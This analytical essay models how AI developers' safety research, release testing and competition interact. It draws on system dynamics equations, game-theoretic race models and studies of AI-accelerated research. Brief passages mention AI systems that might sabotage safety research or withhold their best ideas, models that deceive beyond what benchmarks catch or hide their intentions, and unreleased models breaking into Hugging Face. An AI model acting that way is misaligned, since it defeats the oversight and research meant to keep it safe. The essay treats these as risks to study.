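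Figures on testing time come mainly from a Financial Times report of April 2025. GPT-4 had six months of testing, but testers had only days to evaluate a later model, o3, according to The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*. *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025), an account of the same report, cites eight people familiar with the matter and adds that testing had become less thorough and had fewer resources.

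Calendar time is a poor measure of effort. Fifty people working for two weeks put in about as many hours as four people working for six months. OpenAI also says in a statement on external testing that it gives some outside evaluators early versions of a model, so part of the work can start before the final version is ready. The stock-and-flow model requires the number of person-hours spent testing each release, which developers do not appear to publish.

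If testing did become less thorough, the model's assumptions that every release gets full testing and that deadlines take time only from research are wrong. Deadline pressure at OpenAI may have reduced testing too. Cutting tests saves research time at first, but problems the tests miss can cause incidents that researchers later have to investigate and fix. Repenning and colleagues found much the same in product development, where fixing only the most important defects before launch rarely helped in the long run.

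Former and current employees describe pressure from deadlines. In an essay for The Atlantic, quoted in Reuters' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’* (2026), Robinson wrote that OpenAI "sprints from one launch to the next" without enough care. He also criticised its reliance on "iterative deployment", which means releasing systems and strengthening safeguards as problems emerge. OpenAI responded that it pauses training or holds back models when it needs to slow down.

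The New York Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026) describes emails in which two employees warned that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. Executives told them the tests had to move as quickly as possible so that the models could come out on time.

These accounts are good evidence that deadlines affected safety decisions at OpenAI, but weak evidence for the trap itself, because none of them shows that researchers gave up longer-term work or that doing so made later tests require more work. The closest sign is OpenAI's defence of its treatment of the superalignment team, in which it put more weight on testing models under development than on theoretical work for future ones, but that could have been a considered change of strategy. Testing for the trap would require records of how safety staff divided their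 hours over several launches and how much work each launch took.

### When release work makes later testing cheaper

The model also assumes that staff learn nothing useful from release testing, which is surely too pessimistic. Outside evaluators have tested OpenAI's models with METR's measure of the length of tasks a model can complete and with SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test. Evaluators can reuse such tests on later models. Testing can also produce data on how models fail, which researchers can use to design better tests.

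To include this, let each person-year of testing add a fraction $f$ of what a person-year of research adds. The equation gains a positive term:

$$\frac{dP}{dt} = 0.01\left(100 - \frac{10n}{P}\right) + 0.01f\,\frac{10n}{P} - 0.4P.$$

If testing is $f$ times as productive as research, the highest sustainable release rate becomes $6.25/(1-f)$ releases a year, for $f$ up to one half. At $f = 1/2$, the limit doubles from 6.25 to 12.5.

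A much smaller value of $f$ removes the trap at six releases a year. At that pace, all 100 researchers are testing once $P$ has fallen to 0.6, and methods worth 0.24 go out of date each year. If $f$ is above 0.24, testing replaces methods faster than they go out of date, and the company recovers without changing its policy. The case for the trap therefore depends heavily on whether a year of testing teaches a safety team less than about a quarter of what a year of research would. Nobody appears to have measured this, and the answer probably differs between teams. A team that runs an existing list of tests by hand learns less than one that builds new tests for each launch.

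Automation reduces the 10 person-years that a release takes to test when $P = 1$. Halving that number also doubles the limit. But if the company uses the saving to release twice as often, it needs as many people testing as before. Repenning and colleagues warn that new tools take time to learn, so introducing them when staff are already overloaded can push an organisation past its tipping point before the tools save any work. AI that does research could also raise the 0.01 by producing more methods per person-year.

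The number of tests a company owns can also give a false impression of $P$. Alan Chan of the think tank GovAI told reporters that the evaluations companies publish before a release may not have represented the settings in which their models were used (Gioino, 2026, *'We can't trust them completely'*). A test that no longer resembles real use is out of date even if it still runs. If faster progress raised the ageing rate from 0.4 to 0.5 a year, the limit would fall from 6.25 releases to 5, and a company making six would start to decline without changing its schedule.

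### More staff, fewer releases or protected research time

Suppose the company has just finished its 2.5-year surge, with $P$ at 0.9 and six releases planned a year. The table compares several responses using the original equation, which assumes that no one learns anything from testing.

| Response | $P$ after 2 years | Eventual level of $P$ | Releases fully tested in 2 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 0.82 | Collapse | 12 |
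| Add 20 experienced researchers | 1.32 | 2.37 | 12 |
| Cut to five releases a year | 1.10 | 1.81 | 10 |
| Cut to four releases a year | 1.29 | 2.0 | 8 |
| No releases for a year, then six a year | 1.44 | 1.5 | 6 |
| Always keep at least 50 people on research | 1.09 | 1.5 | 10 |

Adding staff looks best because it helps without reducing releases. With $S$ researchers the highest sustainable rate is $S^2/1600$, so 20% more people raise the limit from 6.25 releases a year to 9. The effect is large because the existing staff already cover the testing, which leaves all the newcomers free for research. But this requires hiring people who are already trained. If the company hired 20 trainees who contributed nothing for 1.5 years and took up five person-years of their colleagues' time each year, $P$ would first fall to about 0.74. The company would still recover, because the tipping point for a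 staff of 120 is 0.63, but it would have little room for error. If managers responded to the larger staff by releasing nine models a year, they would use up the entire gain.

Reducing releases takes effect immediately and requires no hiring. A one-year pause gives up the most launches but restores $P$ fastest, and about two months without releases would return it to 1.0. Repenning and colleagues likewise suggest skipping a model year when a product runs into serious trouble late in development. They advise against postponing the product instead, because it continues to use resources and then takes attention away from the next one. They also warn that general advice to take on fewer projects rarely changes anything, and propose a strict limit on the number under way.

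In the model, a cancellation saves little time if it comes after staff have done much of the testing, as it did when OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. Repenning and colleagues recommend cancelling weak projects before detailed design begins. An AI developer could do something similar by delaying the training of a model until its safeguards are ready. Anthropic took a step in this direction when it delayed pretraining for a recent model to allow for more security, according to *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026).

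Protecting research time has almost the same effect as cutting to five releases a year. With 50 people reserved for research, the other 50 can fully test only about 4.5 releases a year at first. The company must delay some releases or test them less, and if it keeps releasing six a year, it will skip a quarter of the necessary testing at the start. The rule works better if it is in place before a surge. It would have kept $P$ at 1.25 or higher, safely above the tipping point, and limited the company to about 7.5 fully tested releases a year at the start of the surge instead of nine. Unlike a fixed limit on releases, it also lets the pace rise as testing takes less work.

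Outside testers can help in the same way as extra staff. *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI told Bloomberg it was working more with them. But employees spend some of the time saved giving the testers access, answering their questions and acting on what they find.

A limit on releases would fail if companies used their models internally instead. Mills reports that people at Anthropic and OpenAI have debated whether to keep the most powerful models for internal use only. An Anthropic spokesperson told her that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". The models that broke into Hugging Face were unreleased, so $n$ should count every model that a company's staff put to use, whether or not it is released.

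## How research effort and AI labour produce safety methods

The release-testing model treated all research time as equally productive. But two safety teams of the same size can differ greatly in output, depending on their experience and how much time and computing power they have for research. AI systems also now do some of the research, and staff counts don't include them.

### Diminishing returns and ageing methods

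Even among equally skilled researchers, the hundredth usually adds less than the tenth, because a team starts with its most promising projects and later arrivals may duplicate each other's work. Let $H$ be research effort, in trained person-years per year. A simple equation for the stock of safety methods, $P$, is

$$\frac{dP}{dt} = AH^{\eta} - \mu P,$$

where $A$ is productivity, $\eta$ describes the returns to extra effort and $\mu$ is the rate at which methods go out of date. The release-testing model had $A = 0.01$, $\eta = 1$ and $\mu = 0.4$. Values of $\eta$ below 1 mean diminishing returns.

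The stock of methods settles at $AH^{\eta}/\mu$. If $\eta$ is 0.5, a company has to quadruple its research effort to double the stock. Halving the ageing rate would also double it, without extra staff, so a company benefits from choosing research whose results will still apply to the next generation of models.

Faster capability progress raises the ageing rate of safety methods, because a stronger model may solve every problem in an old test or get around a safeguard that stopped its predecessor.

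### A model of when to spend money on safety

The most fully worked-out model of this kind is about donors, not AI developers. Cook and Corlouer (2022), in *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*, ask how fast a donor should spend a fund meant to make the arrival of AGI go well. The fund $M$ grows at the rate $r$. The donor spends $x_R$ a year on research and $x_I$ a year on gaining influence over AI development, which build up stocks of research, $R$, and influence, $I$. With depreciation rates as positive numbers, the equations are

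$$\frac{dM}{dt} = rM - x_R - x_I,$$

$$\frac{dR}{dt} = x_R^{\eta_R}R^{\alpha_R} - \mu_R R, \qquad \frac{dI}{dt} = c(t)\,x_I^{\eta_I}I^{\alpha_I} - \mu_I I.$$

The exponents $\alpha_R$ and $\alpha_I$ are positive if a larger stock makes further additions easier, and negative if it makes them harder. The factor $c(t)$ falls over time as more groups compete for influence. The research stock includes skilled researchers and safe AI models as well as technical knowledge, so it is broader than $P$.

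Research and influence combine into a single measure of preparedness, $Z$, which determines the probability $Q$ that AGI goes well if it arrives at that moment:

$$Z = \left(\gamma R^{\rho} + (1-\gamma)I^{\rho}\right)^{1/\rho}, \qquad Q = \frac{1}{1+e^{-l(Z-Z_0)}}.$$

Here $\gamma$ is the weight on research, and $\rho$ describes how easily research can replace influence. The second formula is an S-shaped curve with its midpoint at $Z_0$ and a steepness of $l$. On its flat lower part, a little more preparedness hardly helps. The donor chooses a spending schedule that makes

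$$\int_0^{\infty} Q(t)\,\phi(t)\,e^{-0.02t}\,dt$$

as large as possible, where $\phi(t)$ is the probability density of AGI arriving at time $t$. The last factor allows for other events, such as an unrelated catastrophe, that would make the work useless.

The model has about 40 adjustable inputs. Cook supplied the default values and spent "at least five minutes thinking about each, sometimes no more." The default for $\eta_R$ is 0.3, so doubling research spending produces only 23% more research a year, and producing twice as much research takes about ten times the spending.

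By default, research depreciates at 3% a year, so it loses half its value in 23 years. At the release-testing model's rate of 0.4, this would take 1.7 years. Cook based the 3% on a guess that 1% to 30% of research on the language models of 2022 would still be useful if AGI arrived in 2050. But the calculation uses 38 years between those dates instead of 28. Over 28 years, the guess implies a rate of 4% to 16%, so the default is probably too low even on Cook's assumptions.

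The table shows the best average annual spending for 2022–2030, as a share of the fund. Ranges appear where the paper's text gives different figures.

| Difficulty of making AGI go well | Median arrival in 2030 | Median arrival in 2040 | Median arrival in 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 25% | 18% | 15% |
| Medium | 30% | 12% | 10% |
| Hard | 35% | 6–8% | 5–9% |

Cook and Corlouer estimated that donors were spending at most 3% a year, so every cell of the table implies that they should have spent more. A harder problem lowers the best spending rate when AGI is far off and raises it when AGI is close. If AGI is far off, a donor facing a hard problem starts on the flat part of the curve and does better to save until there is enough money to reach the steep part, but if AGI is close there is no time to save.

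Compared with spending a constant 4% a year, the best schedule raises the donor's objective by 39% for a problem of medium difficulty and a 2030 median, but by less than 2% for a hard problem and a 2050 median. In a later addition, Cook let nearly all the inputs vary at random and found that the best constant rate was 4–6% a year. That is more than donors were spending but far below the highest figures in the table.

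### The effect of shorter timelines

Cook and Corlouer cited a median forecast of 2040 for AGI from the forecasting site Metaculus. In November 2026, Cotra wrote in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that if the recent acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation would imply superintelligence within a year. Even a much more cautious forecast would now be closer to the table's first column than to the others.

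Entering a nearer date favours faster spending. It also requires a different shape for $\phi$, because the model's curve starts at zero and gives little weight to the first few years. The available funds have also changed, because more than half of the $32.3 billion behind the paper's estimate was the fortune of Sam Bankman-Fried, whose company FTX collapsed weeks after publication.

More seriously, the model assumes that money produces research immediately. In the staffing model, training takes an average of 1.5 years, so a new trainee does the equivalent of only about 0.27 person-years of trained work in the first 12 months. If AGI were a year away, a donor or developer could triple its hiring budget and get little extra research.

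Cook made a similar assumption about what the paper calls a fire alarm, a final period in which everyone knows that AGI is near. In that period, $\eta_R$ falls to 0.05, and doubling research spending produces only 3.5% more research. Cook and Corlouer add that someone who expects capable AI assistants by then should set the returns much higher. With short timelines, the value of late spending depends largely on whether AI can do safety research.

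### Carlsmith's two feedback loops

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith analysed this possibility in 2025, in a series of essays on the alignment problem. In what he calls the AI capabilities feedback loop, better AI systems do more of the research that produces still better ones. In the AI safety feedback loop, people use sufficiently safe AI systems to improve their methods for handling more capable ones, which they can then safely use too.

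Carlsmith argues that the safety loop must either outpace the capability loop or restrain it. Outpacing means extending the range of AI that people can develop safely before capabilities reach the limit of that range. Restraining means using AI to improve risk assessment and to help companies and governments slow down when they need to, for example by making agreements easier to verify. If capability research can use vast amounts of AI labour while safety research still depends on human labour, which is slow and scarce, he expects disaster unless the problem turns out to be easy or development slows a great deal.

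The best time to use AI for safety would be what Carlsmith calls a "sweet spot", when AI systems can radically improve safety work but cannot yet disempower humanity. If society can tolerate only a limited pause, he thinks the pause should come then, because each month would produce much more research than a month of pausing earlier. But he acknowledges that an earlier pause might make a later one easier, and that people have good reason to doubt anyone who promises to pause at the last second.

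Safety research done by AI can be hard to check. Carlsmith distinguishes work with a clear numerical measure of success, work that people can check with experiments or proofs, and conceptual work that people can judge only by thinking about it. Capability research has many tasks of the first kind. Much safety research is ordinary experimental science, which people have a good record of evaluating, but some is conceptual, such as deciding what would count as evidence that a system far more capable than its overseers is safe. Carlsmith hopes that automated experimental work can improve the methods for checking conceptual work. Developers would still have to deal with AI systems that deliberately sabotage their research or withhold their best ideas.

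The necessary abilities may also arrive too late. Safety is a young field with few experts and few good examples to train on, so AI might become good at capability research first. If AI doubles the productivity of capability researchers every year and starts doing the same for safety researchers a year later, safety research will from then on have half the AI assistance that capability research has. If productivity doubles every six months instead, the same one-year lag leaves safety research with a quarter.

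Some critics deny that safety research has a feedback loop comparable to the one in capabilities research. A better model can work directly on its successor, but a better safety method usually does not make the next model a better researcher. In Carlsmith's account, there is a loop because safety methods let people safely use stronger AI. This holds only if the company waits for those methods before using stronger models. If it uses its strongest models regardless, safety researchers still get better tools, but their results do not affect which models the company uses next, so capabilities progress influences safety research but not the reverse.

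One reply is that AI labour could be so plentiful that safety needs only a modest share. Suppose a company's AI systems work at 50 times human speed and together do 3 million researcher-years of work a year. If 20% of that work goes to safety, in two months the company gets the equivalent of 12,000 people working on safety for more than eight years. These numbers are guesses, and the reply depends on the AI systems trying hard to do good work even when nobody can check it, which is a large part of what the critics doubt.

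As Carlsmith understands their position, the leaders of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute are more pessimistic. They think AI cannot help safely until there is radical progress in alignment, and that even this progress may require people with technologically enhanced abilities, so the world would need a long pause. Carlsmith agrees that restraint is extremely important but thinks it would be foolish to give up on AI labour before seriously trying to use it.

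### How much AI speeds up capability research

The best evidence on the capabilities loop comes from a study of Anthropic by the evaluator METR, summarised in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026). Over 11 weeks between August and October 2026, a small METR team reviewed data on released and unreleased models, computing power, staffing and employee surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees. The team estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. It was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the speed-up, and tentatively attributed about 80% of it to AI assistance.

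*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives a baseline of March 2024 to October 2025 and an uncertainty range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times the earlier pace. Lorica reports a range of 1.1 to 2.9, depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and a figure of 1.4 when it included other companies' models. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration in the next year.

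METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. Outsiders therefore cannot rebuild METR's estimate from the published data, but Anthropic's own statements support it. According to Cotra, the company's IPO filing warned that it "may imminently meet" its threshold for dramatic acceleration, which is met when AI has plausibly doubled the pace of progress. She concludes from METR's findings that Anthropic has already crossed it. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR considered it plausible that the company's July models had crossed an early warning threshold, although it agreed that they posed a low risk of catastrophe.

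Measured progress is better evidence than employees' impressions. In May, METR (2026) criticised an earlier Anthropic risk report for relying on a staff survey. It objected to the survey's sample size and framing, and said that people find it hard to judge how much AI speeds up their work.

Thomas Kwa of METR argues that counting code has a different weakness, since a large increase in code need not bring an equal increase in research. Suppose coding takes half of a project's time and AI makes it four times as fast. If the other half takes as long as before, the whole project goes only 1.6 times as fast. Even instant coding would at most double the speed. Some of Kwa's colleagues disagree with his assumptions, and researchers can also switch to projects that use more code.

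METR's estimate can be used to work out how much safety effort would have to grow to keep up with capability progress. If methods go out of date at a rate proportional to the pace of that progress, then holding $P$ steady when the pace rises by a factor of $v$ requires research effort to rise by a factor of $v^{1/\eta}$. The first column below uses METR's figures, but the values of $\eta$ are illustrative.

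| Pace of capability progress | Safety effort needed if $\eta = 0.3$ | If $\eta = 0.5$ | If $\eta = 1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 times as fast | 3.1 times | 2.0 times | 1.4 times |
| Twice as fast | 10 times | 4 times | 2 times |
| 2.9 times as fast | 35 times | 8.4 times | 2.9 times |

With strong diminishing returns, hiring cannot plausibly supply the required increase in effort, but AI labour might. The increase is easier to achieve than it looks if capability research has the same diminishing returns, because doubling its pace then also took ten times the effort at $\eta = 0.3$. Safety research keeps up in that case as long as AI multiplies the effort on both sides equally. The table would also overstate the increase needed if many safety methods still worked on new models.

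### Measured results on automated safety research

AI already does better than experienced people at one type of safety work. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) built automated researchers from the model Claude Opus 4.8 and gave each one a known failure to reduce, such as deception or sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Each one searched the literature, proposed a training method, trained a target model for about 30 minutes on one chip, and used the target model's scores on safety benchmarks to look for a better method. It also had to preserve most of the target model's general ability.

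The best methods significantly reduced all ten failures in the study. They also worked on a benchmark the system had not trained for, in longer simulated conversations, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. Twenty-eight experienced researchers had up to eight hours each to develop methods for the same benchmarks, and their methods did worse than the best automated ones. Starting the AI from human ideas did not improve its results.

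The success on larger models is only indirect evidence of a low ageing rate. A method that works on a larger model may outlast the one its inventor tested, but future models can differ in more than size.

Chen and colleagues chose these failures partly because benchmarks could measure success. They contrast these failures with tasks that are hard to supervise, such as finding out what a model knows but does not reveal. Anthropic's *Automated researchers can reliably mitigate alignment failures* (2026) presents the work as a way to help safety research keep pace with AI that increasingly builds itself. It also acknowledges that measuring whether alignment research has succeeded is enormously difficult. For example, a model that scores low for deception may still deceive in ways the benchmark misses.

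Someone has to write the benchmarks first, and AI has been much weaker at that. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's tests of AI on research-related tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) relays MIT Technology Review's account that several of the new tests depend on judgement. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, none of which METR's staff considered useful. In another, models graded philosophical arguments less well than people did.

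These results suggest that automation will first speed up the repair of failures that people have already defined. The growth rate of $P$ would then depend on how quickly people can define new failures. If AI reduced repair time to zero but people still had to write every benchmark, a team that had split its time equally between the two tasks could at most double its output, as in the coding example.

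AI might also help choose which research to do. Anthropic's TASTE test contains 92 pairs of proposals for experimental safety research, and a model has to pick the proposal in each pair that experienced researchers preferred. The company estimates that human researchers agree with the test's answers 77% of the time. Claude Fable 5, the best model it tested, agreed 60% of the time at its highest reasoning effort and 48% at low effort. Guessing would give 50%, and with only 92 pairs, chance can easily move a score by five percentage points.

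Before the researchers discussed their ratings, they agreed with other researchers only 53% of the time, which supports Carlsmith's worry about checking. An AI developer can train a model towards a better benchmark score, but training one towards good judgement is much harder when the experts barely agree on what good judgement is.

### When safety and capability research help each other

Because some safety work also makes models more useful, hiring safety researchers may speed up capability progress. To see when this would defeat the purpose, suppose that a company has $H_c$ capability researchers and $H$ safety researchers, and that each safety researcher adds a fraction $u$ of what a capability researcher adds to capability progress. The ageing rate $\mu$ is proportional to $H_c + uH$. A 1% increase in safety staff then changes the eventual stock of methods by

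$$\eta - \frac{uH}{H_c + uH}$$

per cent. The second term is safety research's share of all capability progress, so extra safety staff increase the stock as long as that share is smaller than $\eta$.

With 250 capability researchers, 50 safety researchers and $u = 0.5$, safety research accounts for about 9% of capability progress. At $\eta = 0.3$, doubling the safety staff would raise the stock of methods by 13% in the long run, compared with 23% if safety work had no effect on capabilities. The side effect therefore removes nearly half of the benefit. This calculation leaves out other harms of faster progress, such as less time to prepare laws. It also leaves out the extra revenue from a more useful product, some of which may pay for safety.

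Progress in AI capabilities also helps safety research. Carlsmith lists tasks for which safety researchers already use AI, including labelling the parts of a neural network, checking a model's written reasoning for signs of cheating, and sorting through experimental transcripts. He also points out that companies want AI to do many other jobs whose results are hard to check, so they have a commercial reason to solve part of the safety problem. Stronger models are also better subjects for some experiments, because researchers can't study how a model hides its intentions until a model is able to hide them.

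AI labour helps a safety team only if the team has access to the strongest models and enough compute to use them. A company could use an internal model to double the productivity of its capability staff while its safety researchers wait for computing time, as OpenAI's superalignment team did.

### The AI Safety Camp model

A 2026 project at AI Safety Camp, a research programme, combined these influences with politics in a simulation with three layers. *Systems Dynamics Model for Pausing AI*, by WillPetillo, lwen2027 and colleagues, describes the bottom layer as the technology and its market, the middle layer as present and expected future harms, and the top layer as the political response. Regulation in the top layer limits growth in the bottom layer, which closes the main balancing loop.

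In the bottom layer, capabilities reinforce themselves through better tools and more investment. Safety research benefits from the same tools and from having more advanced models to study, but those models are also harder to control. Harms and loss of control increase public grievance, which leads to regulation. Activists speed up the move from grievance to regulation, and companies with an interest in growth obstruct it.

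Most quantities run from 0 to 1, and a capability of 1 means full AGI, where many of the assumptions no longer hold. The simulation replaces sudden events, such as a major accident, with a smooth incident rate, so it cannot show how one dramatic accident might change opinion overnight. The group finds that each step between a harm and a law takes time and weakens the pressure for regulation. A transparency law that looks mild could therefore matter if it helps a government respond sooner.

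The group also built a much smaller model of a growing capacity and a limiter meant to stop it. The outcome depends on whether the gap between them adds to the limiter faster than the capacity accelerates. If it does, growth eventually stops. If the two rates are equal, growth is linear, and if the limiter's rate is lower, growth is exponential.

One pair of equations with this behaviour, for a capacity $C$ and a limiter $B$, is

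$$\frac{dC}{dt} = r_C(C-B), \qquad \frac{dB}{dt} = r_B(C-B).$$

Subtracting the second from the first shows that the gap changes at the rate $(r_C - r_B)$ times its own size. If $r_B$ is larger than $r_C$ and the gap starts at $D$, the capacity levels off after rising by $r_C D/(r_B - r_C)$. The table uses the invented values $r_C = 1$ and $D = 10$.

| $r_B$ | Rise in capacity after 2 years | After 10 years | Eventually |
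|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 13 | 20 | 20 |
| 1.1 | 18 | 63 | 100 |
| 1.0 | 20 | 100 | Grows without end |
| 0.9 | 22 | 172 | Grows without end |

After two years, the capacity has risen by 18 in a case where growth will eventually stop and by 22 in a case where it never will. An observer would struggle to distinguish the two cases with measurements as uncertain as METR's. The equations also assume that the limiter responds to the gap immediately. If the response instead starts at zero and lags behind the gap by an average of one year, then even at $r_B = 1.5$ the capacity rises by about 44, rather than 20, before the limiter catches up.

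This limiter restrains the capacity, which grows more slowly as the gap between them narrows. Safety research that only tries to keep up does not restrain capabilities in this way. If the capacity grows at the rate $r_C C$ whatever the limiter does, and the limiter still responds to the gap, the limiter settles at a fraction $r_B/(r_C + r_B)$ of the capacity, or 60% when $r_B$ is 1.5, and the gap grows forever. The same arithmetic applies to a safety team that hires towards a share of a growing staff. Because a response to the present gap always comes too late, safety research could outpace capabilities in Carlsmith's sense only by growing from its own successes or preparing for models that do not exist yet.

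## How competition between developers changes safety effort

The models so far describe one company at a time. In a model that links two companies, each company's progress puts pressure on the other, each can hire the other's researchers, and an accident at one may change behaviour at both.

### Two developers in a race

Suppose that managers at each of two companies want to be $d$ months ahead of the other, and that they move people from safety to capability research when they fall short of that lead. Let $C_i$ be the capability of company $i$'s models, measured in months of progress by a research staff that does only capability work. Let $s_i$ be the share of its research staff working on safety, and $\sigma_i$ the share its managers would choose if they had no rival. Then

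$$s_i = \sigma_i - \beta\,(d + C_j - C_i), \qquad \frac{dC_i}{dt} = 1 - s_i,$$

where $j$ is the other company and $\beta$ is the share of staff that managers move for each month they fall short. Subtracting one company's progress from the other's gives

$$\frac{d(C_1 - C_2)}{dt} = \sigma_2 - \sigma_1 - 2\beta\,(C_1 - C_2).$$

The last term creates a balancing loop, because the company that is behind cuts more safety work and catches up. Each company's progress also leads the other to cut safety work and speed up, which creates a reinforcing loop. The reinforcing loop does not escalate without limit here, because each company restores some safety work as it pulls ahead.

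In an example with invented numbers, each of two companies would give safety 20% of its research staff if it had no rival. Each wants a six-month lead and moves one percentage point of its staff from safety to capability research for every month it falls short. The companies end up level, so each is six months short of the lead it wants and has 14% of its staff in safety, a 30% cut from the level it would choose without a rival.

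The developers have also gained little speed. Capability staff rises from 80% to 86% of the total, which makes progress 7.5% faster if it is proportional to staff, or about 4% faster if it grows with the square root of staff. A manager can probably gain more speed by shortening the tests before a launch, so a race may harm testing more than it reduces the number of safety researchers.

Suppose that company 1 has an incident and permanently raises $\sigma_1$ from 20% to 26%, while $\sigma_2$ stays the same. Company 1's actual safety share jumps from 14% to 20%, then declines as the company slowly falls behind. Eventually both companies have 17% in safety, with company 1 three months behind. Company 1 has lost half of its 6-point increase, and company 2 has added 3 points because it feels less pressure. If company 2 did not put more into safety when ahead, company 1's share would fall back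 to 14%. If the incident alarmed both companies equally, both would go to 20% and neither would fall behind. The balancing loop between incidents and safety effort therefore works best when an incident at one company also worries the other.

Managers also respond to their beliefs about a rival's progress, which may be wrong. If each company overestimates the other's progress by two months, the share of staff working on safety falls by another two percentage points at both. Rumours about unreleased models could cause such overestimates.

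### Hiring between rivals

When safety researchers move between developers, the amount of safety research can change even though the total number of researchers doesn't. Suppose a team's research output grows with the square root of its size, and 20 people leave a team of 40 for a rival's team of 100. The smaller team eventually has 29% fewer methods, while the larger team has only 10% more. This is a bad outcome if an accident at the developer with the smaller team would hurt everyone, although the larger team could limit the damage by publishing its methods.

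Such moves can reinforce themselves, since the team that gains people also gains mentors and becomes more attractive to the next recruit. But competition for staff can also spread good practice. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, writes that when recruits say they chose Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says that once a few have done so, other companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. This forms a balancing loop, in which Anthropic's hiring advantage shrinks as rivals copy the practice and raise their own standards.

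Amodei gives no figures and has a stake in this account of his company. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes the mechanism but suspects that some candidates name a practice to show they would fit in at Anthropic, which would mislead the other companies about how important the practice is. His larger objection is that Anthropic's effort to lead also pushes others to race towards superintelligence. Amodei acknowledges that a leading company has more influence over its rivals but also speeds up the field. In the two-company model, a careful leader may raise its rival's $\sigma$ but also give it a larger gap to close.

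### Rules of behaviour and incentives

The response $\beta$ is an assumption about how managers behave. A system dynamics modeller can look for the rules managers follow in interviews and company records, and can include delays and mistaken beliefs in the model. But managers may abandon a rule when conditions change, for example after a new law.

A game-theoretic model derives each company's choices from its goals. The usual solution is a Nash equilibrium, in which no company can do better by changing only its own choice. Such a model is therefore better suited than a stock-and-flow model to predicting how a new law or agreement would change behaviour, provided that companies understand the consequences of their choices and act accordingly. The game-theoretic models below describe the pressure on safety staff but leave out hiring and training.

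In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, each of three developers chooses a constant share of its computing power for capability research. A fixed 5% goes to safety, and the rest serves customers. Arriving early improves a developer's chance of winning a commercial prize, but a catastrophe at any developer destroys the future profits of all three.

Each month of delay lowers the cumulative hazard, which is the danger added up over the whole period. With $N$ developers, one that is racing accepts another month only if the hazard falls by at least

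$$Nr + \kappa(N-1)\pi.$$

Here $r$ is the monthly discount rate, $\kappa$ measures how much the prize depends on arriving early, and $\pi$ is the prize's share of everything at stake. The discount rate is multiplied by $N$ because each developer ignores the losses its speed causes the others. The second part is the gain from taking the prize from a rival. Under a common rule the threshold is only $r$, because all developers arrive together and one of them wins the prize in any case. With the paper's numbers, the threshold is 8.3% a month in a race and 0.25% under a common rule.

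| Case | Computing power for capability research | Months to AI that surpasses human scientists | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three developers racing | 50% | 18 | 75% |
| Three developers that count all the harm they cause | 3.1% | 37 | 33% |
| Three developers, prize unrelated to speed | 0.33% | 55 | 12% |
| Three developers under a common rule | 0.06% | 69 | 6% |
| Two developers racing | 11% | 28 | 53% |
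| Four developers racing | 95% | 15 | 81% |

Removing the link between speed and the prize closes 63 points of the 69-percentage-point gap between racing and the common rule. If developers already counted all the harm they cause, removing the link would close only 27 points, so how much the prize matters depends on which change comes first. The 18 months and the 75% come from a scenario, and the paper chooses $\kappa$ so that racing developers spend half their computing power on capability research. The calculation therefore shows how strong the contest must be to explain a race of that speed, but not that companies face a contest that strong.

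The paper also tests a rule that requires every developer to use 25% of its computing power for safety. Capability research then rises to 75%, leaving no computing power for customers, and the probability of catastrophe falls only to 54%. The developers use part of the extra safety to go faster. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six companies signed in September 2026, could have a similar weakness, because it provides for safety audits but does not limit speed.

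### When competition raises or lowers safety effort

A developer in *Prizes* speeds up by taking computing power from its customers. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026), firms instead divide scarce resources directly between speed and safety. Each firm gives a larger share to speed as the number of firms grows, so splitting the same resources among more firms reduces the total that goes to safety.

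When the number of firms exceeds a critical number, they race to build AGI even though each expects AGI to do the firm more harm than good. Dziuda explains that they do this "because other firms are racing" (UChicago Harris, 2026). A catastrophe would hurt a firm whether or not it took part in the race, so it may as well try to win. More resources per firm always bring AGI sooner, but they make it safer only when the number of firms is below the critical number.

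In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) are more optimistic about restraint without a government rule. In their model, two firms can change speed at any moment, and each sees what the other does. Safety advances at a fixed rate, slower than a firm's top speed, and both firms face a risk of disaster whenever the leading firm's capabilities exceed what safety can handle.

Restraint can leave both firms better off than racing. Suppose, as an invented example, that racing makes both firms' profits grow by 10% a year and that safety advances at half the racing speed. If both firms pace themselves to match safety, their profits grow by 5% a year with no risk. If racing brings a constant hazard, both do better by pacing together once the hazard exceeds 5% a year, though this shared benefit does not guarantee that they will cooperate. In the paper, racing is the only one of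 the two strategies that lasts at low levels of risk, either can last at intermediate levels, and only pacing lasts at high levels.

Faster safety research makes pacing easier to sustain, but a race is still possible even when safety research advances almost as fast as the firms can. Hidden progress makes pacing harder because a firm can build a larger lead before its rival notices and responds.

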